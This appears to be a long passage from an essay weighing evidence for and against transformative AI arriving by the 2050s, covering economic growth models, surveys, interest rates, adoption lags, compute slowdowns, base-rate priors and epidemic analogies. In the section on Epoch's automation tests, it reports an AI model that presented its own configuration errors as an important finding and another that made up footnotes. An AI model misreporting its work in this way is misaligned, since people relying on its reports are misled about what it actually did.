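Nordhaus, whose "more than 100 years" is the most distant date in Erdil's comparison, looked in economic data for early signs of explosive growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021). In his analysis, the outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, above all labour. If they can do so easily, they account for a growing share of production, and because they also improve fastest, growth keeps accelerating. If they can't, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth slows. Even when capital replaces labour fairly easily and its productivity rises 10% a year, growth takes about 70 years to explode in one of his simulations.

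If explosive growth were approaching, productivity growth should be rising, but it had been slowing. The share of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers should also be heading towards 100%. It was rising, but so slowly that a straight-line projection would not reach the level at which growth takes off in the simulation until about 2100. *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the conclusion as "not before 2100".

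Nordhaus tested whether computers in general had already begun to cause an explosion in economic growth, and his tests answered that question reasonably well. But they used data from before ChatGPT, when software could completely replace few workers, so they provide little evidence about AI that can completely replace many. The tests would be worth repeating with data from 2026 onwards, although national statistics are slow to appear and might not show a sudden change until it was well under way.

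### What five groups expect

In March 2026, Karger and colleagues published a survey of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasts are typically 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long run.

This was true even though the average economist gave a 61.4% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, works as cheaply and reliably as they do, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

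Even when told to assume the rapid scenario, experts forecast growth of only about 4% a year, and the economists 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

Growth of 3.5% instead of 1.7% from now to 2050 would make the US economy about 50% larger than it would otherwise be, which is a large effect by ordinary standards. But in the recipe example, AI would produce a gain of that size by taking over only a third of all work. The economists are therefore assuming either that firms will leave most of AI's abilities unused for more than 20 years, or that something other than labour will hold output back. Some may not have taken the scenario literally. Their answers to it varied much more than their ordinary forecasts did, and some expect far bigger effects than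 the median.

The survey also found that experts disagree about growth mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. Better measurements of AI's abilities would therefore not resolve most of that disagreement.

GDP may also be the wrong measure. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that a growth rate is little help in predicting when particular technologies, such as advanced bioweapons or molecular nanotechnology, will arrive. Measured growth could even fall during full automation because of how statisticians adjust for prices. A forecaster could be right about 3.5% growth and still miss an enormous change in how people live.

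### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so some economists treat market prices as a forecast. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that if markets expected transformative AI soon, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains that people who expect to be much richer want to borrow and spend some of that wealth now. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases lenders have to offer savers a higher return.

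Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong about it.

A simple textbook model shows how informative this evidence is. Suppose the real interest rate is 1% plus the growth rate people expect. If they expect 2% growth, a 30-year bond yields 3%. Now suppose investors think growth might jump to 30% 20 years from now.

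| Chance investors give to the jump | Yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | About 12% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth hardly changes bond yields, because a bond is worth most to its owner if that growth never happens and money is still scarce. Low rates are therefore evidence that most investors weren't confident of such growth, but they can't show whether investors gave it a 10% chance or none.

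It is also uncertain whether good news for AI pushes rates up. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that were good news for AI progress, judging by a crowd forecast. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only 2023 and 2024, they interpreted the falls as a sign that investors expected less growth. In the 2026 version, they suggest that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously.

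Both readings are possible because rates depend on more than average growth. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by Howard Kung and James Paron, likewise questions whether falling yields must reflect lower growth expectations. If investors can expect faster growth while rates fall, low rates are weak evidence that transformative AI is far off.

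### Electricity and the redesigned factory

The most common historical example is electricity. The economist Paul David asked why it took so long to raise productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor report his finding that the gains did not appear in the statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts. Many first electrified by replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor, which saved little because everything else stayed the same. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the factory in the order of the work. They also had to train workers differently and give them more freedom to make decisions. No one knew the best arrangement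 in advance, so firms in many industries had to experiment.

If AI took as long as electricity did, about 40 years, its productivity gains would appear around 2062 counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, or around 2052 counting from the deep learning breakthrough in 2012. Both dates are consistent with forecasts of the 2050s or later, but we can't tell from the history of electricity which starting point to use.

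The comparison with electrification fits the way many firms now add AI to a process designed for people and find that little improves. It is less useful for predicting how long that will last. Building power networks and waiting for old factories to wear out took up part of the 40 years. AI needs new data centres, but customers can use it over the internet on computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people with access to a tool still have to change how they work to use it well. That is a good reason to expect a lag, though not necessarily one of 40 years.

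### The Industrial Revolution and the "horsepower explosion"

Besiroglu told Patel that calling the arrival of advanced AI an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Machines became much more powerful, but farming, transport, law and finance also changed at the same time, and people moved to the cities. Steam engines would have done much less for growth without railways, banks and an urban workforce. By the same reasoning, having many clever AI systems would be only one of the changes needed to transform the economy.

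This is a good objection to forecasts that go straight from superhuman AI research to a transformed world. But Besiroglu himself expects explosive growth, and the same history is one of the best reasons to think it possible. An economist in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous few centuries would have ruled out the tenfold rise in growth that followed. The economists who forecast 3.5% growth even under rapid AI progress rely on a much shorter record of fairly steady growth in rich countries.

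The Industrial Revolution is evidence that economic growth can jump, but not that it can jump quickly, because the supporting changes took generations. Such changes might go faster this time if AI can do much of the planning, engineering and legal work they involve.

### Adoption and productivity so far

A widely quoted US study found that 40% of adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of them used it only occasionally, so it was involved in 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated the gain in labour productivity at between 0.125% and 0.875%.

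Dividing the study's estimated gain by the hours implies that AI made people about 25% more productive while they used it. At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%. Using it in every working hour would raise productivity by 25% once, which is less than one year of explosive growth. AI that helps people only this much can't transform an economy, however quickly they adopt it. It would have to help much more or do the work itself.

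Whether AI is spreading faster than older technologies depends on how adoption is measured. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults used generative AI, whereas only 20% used personal computers after three years. But computers were expensive, and people may have spent more hours on them than they do on generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC by some measures.

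That was before coding agents became common, and AI companies' revenue has since grown many times over, so actual use must have risen a great deal. The effects on jobs are harder to find. Karger and colleagues review several studies from 2025 and 2026 that seem to conflict:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers.
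- Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, which suggests another cause.
- Davis found that employment in highly exposed US sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.
- Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations was still broadly stable.

In the keynote, Narayanan also cited radiologists, who the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted about ten years ago would nearly disappear within five years. Radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically, and there are now more of them than before, partly because faster and cheaper scans increase demand. This is strong evidence against predicting job losses from a model's skill at one task. It is weaker evidence against predicting them from an AI that can also talk to the patient, advise the surgeon and take responsibility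 for the diagnosis.

The figures are largely consistent with the first few years of slow diffusion. They would probably also look like this a few years before a rapid change, because employers still need a person when AI can do most of a job but not all of it.

### AI that can do a whole job

The most important reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may stop being a tool. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* begins by disputing that advanced AI will spread slowly, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

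Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electricity, including how to rearrange the factory floor. An AI that could do a whole job would be more like a new employee. It could use the company's existing software, follow the same instructions as other staff, and ask a manager when something was unclear. Firms hire people all the time without reorganizing. If an established company changed too slowly, a new competitor could start with AI in most roles.

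Nordhaus also saw this difference, although he forecast distant dates. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but cutting it to zero means pilots no longer limit output. In the table of bottlenecks, that second step corresponds to going from the bottom row to having no ceiling.

Narayanan's best argument for slow adoption is that companies can't yet trust AI with whole jobs. An agent that scores 70% might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a company can hand over those tasks and keep the others. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which would make it almost useless without supervision. Narayanan's team measured both accuracy and reliability in models released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He thinks an agent can't yet be general-purpose,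 do high-stakes work and operate without a person all at once, though any two of these are possible together.

But reliability is a property of the model, so AI companies can work on it directly. Improving it would lower one of the main barriers to adoption without requiring firms to reorganise. Other barriers, such as professional licensing and legal liability, would still slow the adoption of AI lawyers and doctors, but would probably slow AI bookkeepers less.

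Physical work is a separate problem, and there is very little research on either side. Epoch AI found only one public attempt to estimate how fast a specific technology could spread after AGI. For that estimate, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and calculated that its energy supply could double in weeks. The result assumes the robots are already available, but many forecasters expect them to take the longest to arrive.

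Dan Williams, who has some sympathy with the sceptics, concedes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) that their strongest arguments are objections only to the speed and scale of the change. Timelines depend on that speed, but the lag from past technologies can easily mislead forecasters. Someone who expects AI to be able to do every job by 2040 could overstate the delay by adding electricity's 40 years and arriving at 2080. By 2040, firms will have spent nearly two decades learning to work with weaker AI, and may already have done much of the slow reorganisation.

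## The case that present methods will stall

Slow adoption delays the effects of AI that already works. Some researchers doubt that present methods will ever produce AI that can do most jobs. On its own, this doubt gives no date. It leads to the 2050s or later only as part of a longer argument with three premises:

1. Today's systems lack some essential ability, and making them bigger won't supply it.
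2. The growth in computing power behind recent progress has to slow around 2030, so companies can't keep making up for the missing ability with more chips.
3. AI then has to wait for new ideas, and the only guide to when they will come is how often such ideas have come before.

The best-known sceptics mostly defend the first premise, and few of them give a date after 2050.

### What the sceptics think is missing

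Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that a system trained on text can't learn how the physical world behaves. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through sight alone. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun wants to build "world models", which learn from video to predict what happens next and use those predictions to plan.

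The comparison shows that text is a narrow source of experience, but it overstates what the child learns from sight. Each moment of vision looks much like the one before, and people who are blind from birth learn to reason without sight. LeCun also doesn't think the missing ability is far off. In October 2024 he expected human-level AI to take several years, if not a decade.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks are unreliable in unfamiliar situations and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 AI would pass no more than two of five tests. The tests were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in any kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and translate published proofs into a form a computer can check. AI has since improved fastest at code and proofs.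 Marcus could still win, but a win would not support any particular date beyond 2029.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked on AI for 50 years, publishes distant dates. Most of the dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) are lower bounds, meaning he thinks the event will not happen before then.

| Target | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| AI with an ongoing existence, in which no day repeats another, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 |
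| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | No earlier than 2030; by 2040, he hopes |
| An affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2035 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 |

Only the last of Brooks's targets is dated beyond 2050, and even that date is a lower limit, so he could expect it in 2055 or in 2200. Most of the targets also involve robots. An AI that sped up science enormously would be transformative by Karnofsky's definition even if it could do no physical work, so Brooks's dates are better evidence about when all jobs will be automated than about when remote work will be.

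Many AI researchers share the doubt about present methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

The question was about methods, though people sometimes cite this figure as evidence for late dates. A respondent who expected a new technique to produce AGI in 2032 could have given the same answer as one who expected AGI in 2150. The sample may also overrepresent skeptics. The Decoder reports that 67% of respondents were academics, who can rarely afford large training runs and who make their careers by finding new ideas. The survey also came before most of the gains from reinforcement learning, which some respondents might now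 count as the new idea they had in mind and others as more scaling.

### How the gaps look in late 2026

Of the arguments that present methods will stall, the evidence has most weakened the claim that AI can't learn from a few examples. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts AI into small, unfamiliar games without explaining the rules or the goal, which the AI has to work out by playing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9%. MindStudio points out that OpenAI used software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models on its chart ran under less favourable conditions. This difference makes the improvement look larger than it was, but a shipped product can preserve its reasoning in the same way. The test's organisers have cautioned that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

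AI has also improved quickly at longer games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Learning on the job is a bigger problem. An employee remembers last month's mistakes, but a language model normally starts each session with the same knowledge it had at the start of the last one. Brooks argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that a coherent agent will need some form of memory for events, and probably a model that updates continuously. Developers can partly make up for this by having an agent write notes and reread them later. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's deadline, but help less with skills that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words.

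The sceptics' best evidence comes from physical work. Brooks points out that a four-year-old can walk into an unfamiliar house, climb a step, and open a door with a kind of handle they haven't seen before. As of mid-2026, he knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot getting around a cluttered home with steps. No one had shown a robot that could reliably do even one of the main tasks in caring for elderly people, such as helping them out of bed. Robots that dance and somersault have usually practised those exact moves on the same kind of floor.

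Brooks thinks companies train robots wrongly, as if they were characters in a video game, and neglect their weight, their momentum and the forces on their bodies. Robots that physically care for people would also need new materials and mechanical designs to do so safely. If he is right, better AI software will not be enough, and robots could lag well behind it. That would delay the automation of all jobs but not necessarily AGI for non-physical work.

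### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can grade, so they can miss the abilities that sceptics think AI lacks. Epoch AI has tried to avoid this by giving AI its employees' work and judging the results as it would judge an employee's.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), researcher Anson Ho gave AI three tasks, and it failed all of them. It rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the results were wrong. It wrote an article that Ho still wanted to rewrite from scratch after giving about forty comments. When it copied a finished article to another site, it made up the footnotes. Ho gave even odds that AI would manage the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028, and the article by about the start of 2029.

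By October, Epoch had expanded the test to 11 tasks and six models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

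In the November round, Hong again gave GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

The rise in the average score from 65% to 82% between two versions of Claude suggests that the methods have not stalled, if the two rounds are comparable. But an average can rise quickly because AI is meeting the last of the easy requirements. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because what remains may be harder. A better test of the sceptics' claim would be whether scores on only the requirements that need judgment rise from one model to the next.

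Freelance work shows a similar pattern. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real projects, in fields such as architecture and video, at least as well as a paid professional. When the index was released, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for the later Claude Fable 5, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.8. AI still fails at more than four-fifths of the projects, but a sixfold rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that present methods can't do this work at all.

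### Why growth in computing power has to slow

AI progress has relied on a very fast increase in chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

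Money sets the clearest limit. The largest cloud companies are investing nearly $700 billion, according to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*. If this is the figure for 2026, new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and each dollar buys 40% more computing every year, spending would have to grow almost 1.8-fold a year. It would reach about $7 trillion in 2030 and $13 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of today's world output. Investors would pay for that only if AI were already earning enormous sums.

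Electricity and equipment cause shorter delays. Introl reports that buyers wait 128 to 144 weeks for a large transformer and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear, and that 54 local moratoriums have blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. It also cites a projection that 30 to 50% of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 will not be ready on time. SemiAnalysis disputes such claims. It finds that most of the supposedly delayed projects were at an early stage, often without finance or equipment orders, and were never likely to open in 2026. It forecasts that they will open in 2028 or later.

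Once the AI industry can no longer divert chips from phones and games, chipmakers will have to build new factories to meet its demand. Factories take several years to build, and that demand might disappear before they open.

Long lead times make continued scaling riskier. A company that can build a data centre in a year can check whether the last one paid off before ordering the next. If it has to order three years ahead and is growing 2.5-fold a year, it must commit to about 16 times its present scale before it can check, and many companies would rather slow down than do that.

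These limits would slow growth without stopping it. If spending levelled off and then grew 5% a year, while chips kept improving by 40% a year, new capacity would grow 47% a year and double about every 22 months. Progress that depended only on computing power would then be about two-fifths as fast as it is when capacity grows 2.5-fold a year.

### A model of the slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms, which improve through experiments that also need compute. Slower growth in compute therefore reduces progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

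Between 2019 and 2025, compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates. The model then implies a simple rule:

future growth rate of the horizon = future growth rate of compute × (past growth rate of the horizon ÷ past growth rate of compute)

If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14.

The researchers checked part of the theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because each family uses the same algorithms throughout. They expected a given percentage increase in training compute to lengthen the horizon by a fixed percentage. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. The gains seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. The researchers don't consider two families decisive evidence.

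The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth stays close to its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows.

| Tasks AI can complete | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One week long, 50% success | 2 years |
| One month long, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month long, 80% success | 7 years |
| One week long, 50% success, if returns to compute are diminishing | 7 years |

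Later milestones slip further because AI has to cover more of the distance after the slowdown begins.

AI has already progressed faster than this forecast predicted. Even without a slowdown, the old trend would have taken GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours and 17 minutes to a 40-hour week in about early 2028, but METR found AI completing week-long tasks in November 2026. Over the past year, the horizon has grown about tenfold, while new computing capacity has grown only 2.5-fold. The leading companies' research compute may have grown faster than the industry's, and reinforcement learning may have given a temporary boost. If neither explains the difference, algorithms are improving in a way the model doesn't account for.

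The model also assumes that experiments need compute and that extra researchers make no difference, which rules out a software feedback loop. Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model and found that halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. That result assumes the research workforce grows at the pace of OpenAI's staff, about 1.6-fold a year. It would not hold if AI greatly increased the amount of research.

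Even a severe slowdown in compute growth would not by itself delay transformative AI until the 2050s. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so if new capacity doubled only every 22 months, the horizon would double about that often. If this slowdown started today, the five to six doublings from a working week to a working year would take until early 2037.

A sceptic can reach a later date by starting from real work instead of METR's tidy tasks. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on research tasks that take a few hours. Going from three-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year requires more than nine doublings, which would take until 2044. Requiring a higher success rate would add several more years. This is probably the best argument that slower compute growth leads to a date near 2050, but it assumes that the slowdown has already begun and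 that AI does almost nothing to speed up its own progress.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that late dates would need new assumptions if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. AI is close to that on METR's tasks but nowhere near it in OpenAI's internal results.

### Guessing when a new idea will come

If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, forecasters can't extrapolate a trend to predict when it will arrive. But they do know that people have been trying and failing to build human-level AI since 1956, when a workshop gave the field its name. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2021, uses that record to estimate the probability of AGI by a given year.

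The traditional method is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 in *n* + 2. With 70 failures from 1957 to 2026, the chance for 2027 is 1 in 72, or 1.4%. But the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the field's first year, which is absurd.

Davidson replaced that 50% with an estimate based on what people know about difficult research, such as how often an ambitious scientific field achieves its central aim within a few decades. His preferred estimate for the first year was 1 in 300. The chance for the next year is then:

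1 ÷ (1 ÷ first-year chance + number of failed years)

| First-year chance | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 25% | 2097 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 12% | 2195 |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 6% | 2395 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 3095 |

These medians depend almost entirely on the first-year chance, which is a guess. The calculation also gives 1957 the same weight as 2026, although AI research now uses far more people and chips. Davidson therefore tried other versions that count trials by growth in research effort or computing power, so that one year of rapid growth contains many trials. After weighing the versions, he put the chance of AGI at about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%, and at about 20% by 2100.

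Davidson intended these figures as a starting point, before a forecaster considers how capable AI has become. Someone who uses them as a final forecast in late 2026 must believe that the progress of the past few years is no evidence that AGI is closer. Even LeCun and Brooks don't claim this, and Brooks thinks coding assistants have made real progress, though in a narrow field.

### How a falling yearly chance moves the median

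Most sceptics give present methods some chance of producing AGI. They can combine the three premises by assuming a fairly high yearly chance of AGI until growth in compute slows, and a lower chance afterwards.

Suppose first that the chance is 5% every year from 2027. The probability that AGI still hasn't arrived is 0.95 after one year, 0.95² after two, and so on. It falls below half in the 14th year, so the median is 2040.

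Now suppose the yearly chance drops to 2% after 2032. Six years at 5% leave a 73.5% probability that AGI hasn't arrived. Another 20 years at 2% bring that probability just below half, and the median moves to 2052. The two forecasts are identical through 2032, so the absence of AGI by then would not show which is better.

The same calculation with other numbers shows when a slowdown matters.

| Yearly chance, 2027 to 2032 | Median if it is 1% afterwards | 2% afterwards | 3% afterwards |
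|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2083 | 2058 | 2049 |
| 5% | 2071 | 2052 | 2045 |
| 10% | 2039 | 2036 | 2035 |

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, it has a 47% chance of arriving by the end of 2032, so even a steep drop in the yearly chance after that leaves the median in the 2030s. A sceptic who defends a median in the 2050s therefore has to show that progress will slow and also be fairly confident that present methods won't produce AGI before the slowdown. Recent results on benchmarks and real work make that confidence harder to defend than it was in 2025.

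### Whether AI could find the missing ideas

Base rates describe how often human researchers have made such discoveries. If AI does much of the research, there will be more attempts each year. In the example above, if AI doubled the later yearly chance from 2% to 4%, the median would move from 2052 to 2042.

The missing idea may also be in print already. In 2018 Brooks predicted that AI's next big advance would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would come from work already published. He now identifies it as the large language model, which relies on a paper from June 2017 and in 2023 became widely accepted as the next big thing. If another such paper already exists, a similar delay of about six years would end by the early 2030s. Brooks is less hopeful. Today's models are expensive to train and run, which gives companies a strong reason to look for replacements, but he expects several candidates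 by 2036 and no clear winner.

So far AI has not shown much ability to invent new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement.

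This was a demanding test, because a published success is usually the best of many ideas, most of which failed. Few human researchers could match a chosen paper on request. The result also comes from comparison with only one technique. But it fits Epoch's finding that models mostly reuse existing ideas, and it gives little support to forecasts that rely on AI making a conceptual breakthrough soon.

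New ideas also need testing, and the most important ones may need large training runs. AI therefore has its best chance of finding them in the next few years, while companies are still adding chips quickly. If AI becomes good at inventing only in 2035, there will be many more ideas to test, but the supply of chips will be growing much more slowly.

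## Epidemics and S-curves as arguments about speed

Forecasters who expect transformative AI soon and those who expect a slowdown often look at the same rising curve and disagree about where it goes next. Both groups compare it to an epidemic. The first group points to how suddenly Covid-19 arrived, while the second points out that every epidemic levels off.

### How an epidemic grows

Epidemiologists describe how fast a disease spreads with its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each case infects. If *R* is 2 and each round of infection takes five days, one case leads to two new cases after five days, four after ten, and 1,024 after 50. This is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor each period.

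In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gives two shortcuts for estimating exponential growth. Something that grows by x% a week doubles in roughly 72/x weeks, and ten doublings multiply it by about 1,000. An outbreak growing 18% a week therefore doubles about every four weeks and becomes about a thousand times larger in 40 weeks.

Growth slows as the disease runs out of people to infect. If *R* starts at 2, each case causes only one new case once half the population is immune, because half of the contacts that would have spread the disease are now with immune people. New cases peak at that point and then decline, but the epidemic infects about 80% of people before it ends. If *R* starts at 3, the peak comes when two-thirds are immune, and about 94% eventually catch the disease. These figures assume that people mix evenly and don't change their behaviour.

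The simplest curve with this shape is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

size at time *t* = *K* ÷ (1 + (*K* ÷ *N*₀ − 1) × e^(−*rt*))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *N*₀ is the starting size and *r* is the initial growth rate. While the size is tiny compared with *K*, growth is almost exactly exponential. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, where the size is half of *K*, and then flattens. Real epidemics follow this curve only roughly.

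### The comparison with early 2020

In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, compared doubts about AI to early doubts about Covid-19. He wrote that anyone who extrapolated the case counts could already see what was coming, while politicians and journalists still treated a pandemic as unlikely. He thought commentators were repeating the mistake by judging AI on its current errors and ignoring the steady growth in METR's time horizons.

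Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, brought the comparison to a much larger audience in *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). He asked readers to recall February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric and the world was about three weeks from changing completely. He thought AI was at the same stage of something much bigger than Covid. His evidence came mostly from his own job, where he would describe an app, leave for four hours, and come back to find that AI had built and tested it.

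The comparison with epidemics accurately reflects how small exponential growth can look until late. When a disease is three doublings from reaching everyone, only an eighth of people have had it, so a low level today is a poor reason to dismiss a trend. Kucharski suggests writing down predictions and checking them later, because people tend to forget how badly they misjudged this kind of growth.

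The fact that some people who looked foolish for worrying about Covid in February 2020 turned out to be right is not evidence for any other alarm. Covid comes to mind because the people who worried about it were right. SARS also spread exponentially at first, in 2003, but health authorities contained it after about 8,000 cases.

The podcaster John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objected that Covid cases followed a logistic curve. Roughly a billion people have reported infections, so the total can't grow tenfold again. He expects people to experience AI as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. Yet he also thinks AI is far from its own limit. If its power depends on energy, he reckons it could grow tenfold perhaps 15 more times before it uses all the Sun's output.

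A ceiling that high gives no reason to expect a slowdown soon. Even a much lower ceiling might not be reassuring, since Covid levelled off only after infecting most people on Earth. A critic who argues for a late date on the grounds that every exponential ends has to show that this one ends before AI becomes transformative.

Coogan's explanation also leaves out that Covid's first wave ended because people stayed at home. A national survey in Spain in the spring of 2020 found antibodies in only about 5% of people, so most of the population could still catch the virus.

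Other critics object that AI doesn't spread by contact. Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, points out that a virus spreads regardless of human institutions, whereas AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. Nicolle Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, notes that the bank Morgan Stanley took about two years to move an AI assistant for its financial advisers from pilot to full rollout. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, accept that AI completes complex tasks at record speed but call Shumer's other conclusions irresponsible.

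They are right that adoption takes time, though Shumer had said so himself. He thought AI could be capable of causing massive disruption by the end of 2026, with the effects then taking a while to spread through the economy. AI also keeps improving while companies adopt it. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the tasks AI can complete become about 100 times longer in two years, so a company may finish a rollout with a far more capable product than the one it tested.

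### Why early data barely reveal a ceiling

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially doubles every period. The table shows how it grows with two different ceilings and with none.

| Periods | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 114 | 126 | 128 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 7,662 | 32,768 |

After five periods, the curve with the lower ceiling is only 3% below the one that grows forever. After ten it is half as high, and after 15 it is only a small fraction as high.

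A logistic curve falls below the exponential it initially follows by about the same percentage as the share of its ceiling it has reached, so at a tenth of the ceiling it is about 10% lower. METR's estimate of any one AI model's time horizon could be off by a factor of more than two, and an error that large can hide the difference between the curves until the logistic is halfway to its ceiling. Combining estimates from many models helps, but the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data.

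METR has seen no slowdown in its results. One reason it gives for not fitting a logistic curve to them is that, when only the left-hand side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

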